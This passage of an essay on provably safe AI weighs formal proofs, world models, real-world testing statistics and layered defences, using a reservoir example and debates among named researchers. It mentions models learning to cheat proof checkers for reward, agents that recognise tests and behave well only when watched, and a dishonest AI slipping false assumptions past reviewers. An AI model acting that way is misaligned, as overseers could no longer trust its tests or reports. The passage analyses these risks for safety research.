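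Omohundro replied that the machine wouldn't have to predict anything. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine refuses everything else. That is an action guarantee, like the lock on the gates. It also blocks unlisted variants, which a list of banned sequences would let through. But the machine would refuse harmless new sequences until the board approved them, and the board could make mistakes that the proof doesn't cover. Dickson's objection therefore defeats a proof that the machine's products are harmless, but not Omohundro's narrower proof.

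Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot that answers questions about anything. Dickson points out that even a true statement can mislead people when taken out of context, and that developers can't know who will read it. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do, but recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann argues that securing these would make it harder for AI or its users to cause large-scale havoc.

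Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when explaining why guarantees matter. The complaint is fair, although Hatfield-Dodds notes that the two arguments often come from different people. A proof about the electrical grid would be worth having, but it wouldn't show that the AI systems people talk to every day are safe.

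Even a perfect model needs measurements to start from. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill about 70 million hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Ammann answers that a model made of ranges doesn't need complete measurements. The reservoir proof supports this, because it uses only the empty space and limits on the inflow, with no data about clouds. This approach doesn't help much with brains, because nobody knows comparable limits for them.

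### Help from AI, and trust in the machine

Dickson expected AI to get better at writing proofs, but thought that only superintelligent AI would transform the work on models and specifications, which would be too late. Proof writing did improve quickly. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate for one kind of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI's success rate at writing code together with a proof of its correctness was 82% in the language Dafny, but only 27% in Lean. The much larger proofs of 2026 are consistent with Dickson's distinction between writing proofs and specifying what to prove, since people still have to trust the descriptions that the proofs start from.

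Ammann expects AI to help with those descriptions too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising consequences of a specification. People would still have to be able to check everything, so that a dishonest AI couldn't slip in a false assumption. This seems realistic for a model the size of the reservoir's, but human checking might provide little assurance for a model that only an AI could have written.

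A buyer also can't tell from a proof whether the machine on the table is the one the proof describes. Somebody may have swapped a chip, and the user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need constant, thorough inspections. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secret keys when anyone tampers with it. Such measures would help, but they depend on physical devices too. Unless the world model covers those devices, the sum needs a fifth term for the chance that the owners have the wrong machine.

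Omohundro's most general reply is that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit its flaws. This is an argument for the second half of MIRI's message, and it is most convincing for software, where attackers already exploit flaws. But it gives no reason to think that *s* and *w* are small, and attackers can exploit a wrong assumption as well as a bug.

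Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone who proves a system safe in a model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since they still have to show that the model matches the world. Moving the problem can be worthwhile, though, because it becomes an explicit assumption that people can challenge. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that monitoring a system would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, but a monitor can lower the total risk by catching a mistake in the world model, which the proof takes for granted.

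### Two bets

Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try, that the project would fail in design or manufacture, or that somebody would pick the lock. A co-author of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper took the other side, betting $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

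Hatfield-Dodds wins if no verified design with at least three working copies exists by the end of 2026, or if somebody then picks the lock. The other side wins if experts have seriously tried to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts may study the design beforehand. As of early December 2026, the first deadline is less than four weeks away. At these stakes, the bet is good for Hatfield-Dodds only if the chance of winning is above 91%, while the other side needs a chance of just over 9%. If no design exists by the deadline because nobody tried to make one, that will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

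The bet also shows that even a lock is hard to specify. The bettors left disputes to an arbiter because any definition of "picking" is likely to have loopholes. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covers the defeat of another supposedly unpickable lock, which apparently had no formal proof. One reader argued that a sensitive enough instrument can always detect something about a lock's inner workings. Another replied that unpickable locks do exist if you limit the picker's effort.

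The second bet is about *e*. In 2026 a bug in Lean's core checker let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, although reviewers could tell it was a trick. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof would survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max thinks one will, because companies reward models in training for proofs that pass the checker, and models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks Lean gives experts so many ways to inspect a proof that they would quickly notice a flawed one. The bet runs into 2027.

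### What testing can add

Tests in the real world can reveal mistakes in all the terms of the sum, because a real flood season doesn't depend on the owners' model. If the agent fails in each season with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean seasons in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the owners can rule out every value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The upper limit therefore satisfies

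*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, which gives *p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 seasons without a failure, the limit is about 1% per season. If the agent had failed in one of them, the limit would be about 1.6%.

Real-world testing would take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. To show that an agent fails less than once in a billion hours, the owners would need to run it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running at the same time would still need 342 years. Simulating seasons is much quicker, but a simulator is a world model, so these tests could share the proof's mistakes.

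Testing and proof can still support each other. Suppose the owners see a 3% chance that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong, and such a mistake would flood the town in one season out of ten. Twenty seasons without a flood would lower the 3% to about 0.4%. But if the mistake would cause a flood in only one season out of a thousand, those twenty seasons would lower it only to 2.9%. Tests are good at finding mistakes that often cause floods, but for those that rarely do, the owners still depend on flood marks and the judgement of hydrologists.

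### When the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the future will resemble them. Recording 300 seasons at one dam would take 300 years, so the owners might combine ten years of records from 30 dams that use the same agent. But the same storms may hit all 30. If a storm that makes the agent fail at one dam would make it fail at every dam, the 300 seasons count as only ten, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. And if storms get heavier in a warmer climate, even 300 independent seasons don't represent the conditions the agent will face.

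Changes to the agent cause the same problem. If the contractor sends a patch every week, each version runs for only 168 hours, and that many hours without failures shows only that its failure rate is below about 1.8% an hour. The owners can count hours from earlier versions only if they have reason to think the patch didn't change the relevant behaviour, and a proof could provide that reason.

An agent that notices tests can invalidate the calculation. Suppose it recognises 99 out of 100 tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. Then only about three of 300 clean tests provide any information, and three clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. More tests of the same kind would lower that limit only slowly. A better approach is to make the tests harder to recognise, or to restrict what the agent can do whether or not it believes anyone is watching.

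Testing finds common failures much more easily than it rules out rare ones. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of runs and can't tell a test from real use. A hundred tests would then have a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once.

### Several imperfect defences

Since no single method brings the risk close to zero, an obvious answer is to combine several. If three defences each miss one failure in ten, and they miss them independently, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same failures because they share a weakness, one in ten still gets through. In a 2013 online discussion about layered defences for AI, one side argued that an extra layer must add some safety, and the other that an AI much more intelligent than people would find a hole common to every layer. The first side is right as long as nobody becomes less careful because of the extra layer,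 but how much safety it adds depends on how different it is from the others. A mechanical stop on the gates would probably add more than a second program trained on the same data as the first, which is likely to miss many of the same failures.

Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback, but only for finding out that an approach has failed while there is still time to abandon it. He worried that people would fix whatever had set off the alarm and carry on. If a gauge upstream of the reservoir reads 310 cubic metres a second, for example, the owners could raise the model's limit from 300 to 310 and rerun the proof. But the reading shows that the method used to get 300 was wrong, so the river may well reach 400.

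### Aiming for full or partial safety

Researchers with limited time also have to decide how much safety to aim for. Fox and Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* (2013), criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known, for planning to develop a perfect theory of friendly AI and then build it. They preferred a 40% chance of finding a method that is only 40% safe to a 10% chance of finding one that is completely safe. The ambitious aim gives a 10% chance of a safe outcome, while the modest one gives

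*0.4 × 0.4 = 16%*

They also reasoned that teams that don't wait for a perfect theory will probably build advanced AI first, and that only a method that works on those teams' messy designs could make them safer. Even a design based on a perfect theory would be built with compromises and errors, so it would need the same partial protections. Researchers can also pursue both aims. If the two efforts' chances of success are independent, and people fall back on the partial method when the full one fails, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16, or about 24%.

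Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was imaginary. He had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working, and he was sure the real chance was zero. He thought that only people who hold themselves to a higher standard think a problem through in enough detail to find that their first design fails. The comparison is sensitive to this number. If the partial method is less than 25% safe, the ambitious aim is better, because 0.4 × 0.25 is 10%.

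The risk also depends on how many times the method has to work. If an AI redesigns itself five times, and the method has a separate 40% chance of keeping it safe each time, the chance that it stays safe throughout is about 1%. Including the 40% chance of finding the method in the first place, the overall chance is about 0.4%. Yudkowsky said that MIRI's real aim was to avoid this kind of repeated risk, not to reach 100%.

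However, Fox and Sotala rightly warned about overconfidence. They said that when somebody estimates by intuition that other approaches are 99% certain to fail, the real figure is more like 70%. The same doubt applies to the 10% and both 40% figures. The reservoir's owners can improve their estimates because engineers can study small dam failures before a large one happens. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI whose first serious failure might be the last, so the choice between the two aims for such an AI depends on guesses.
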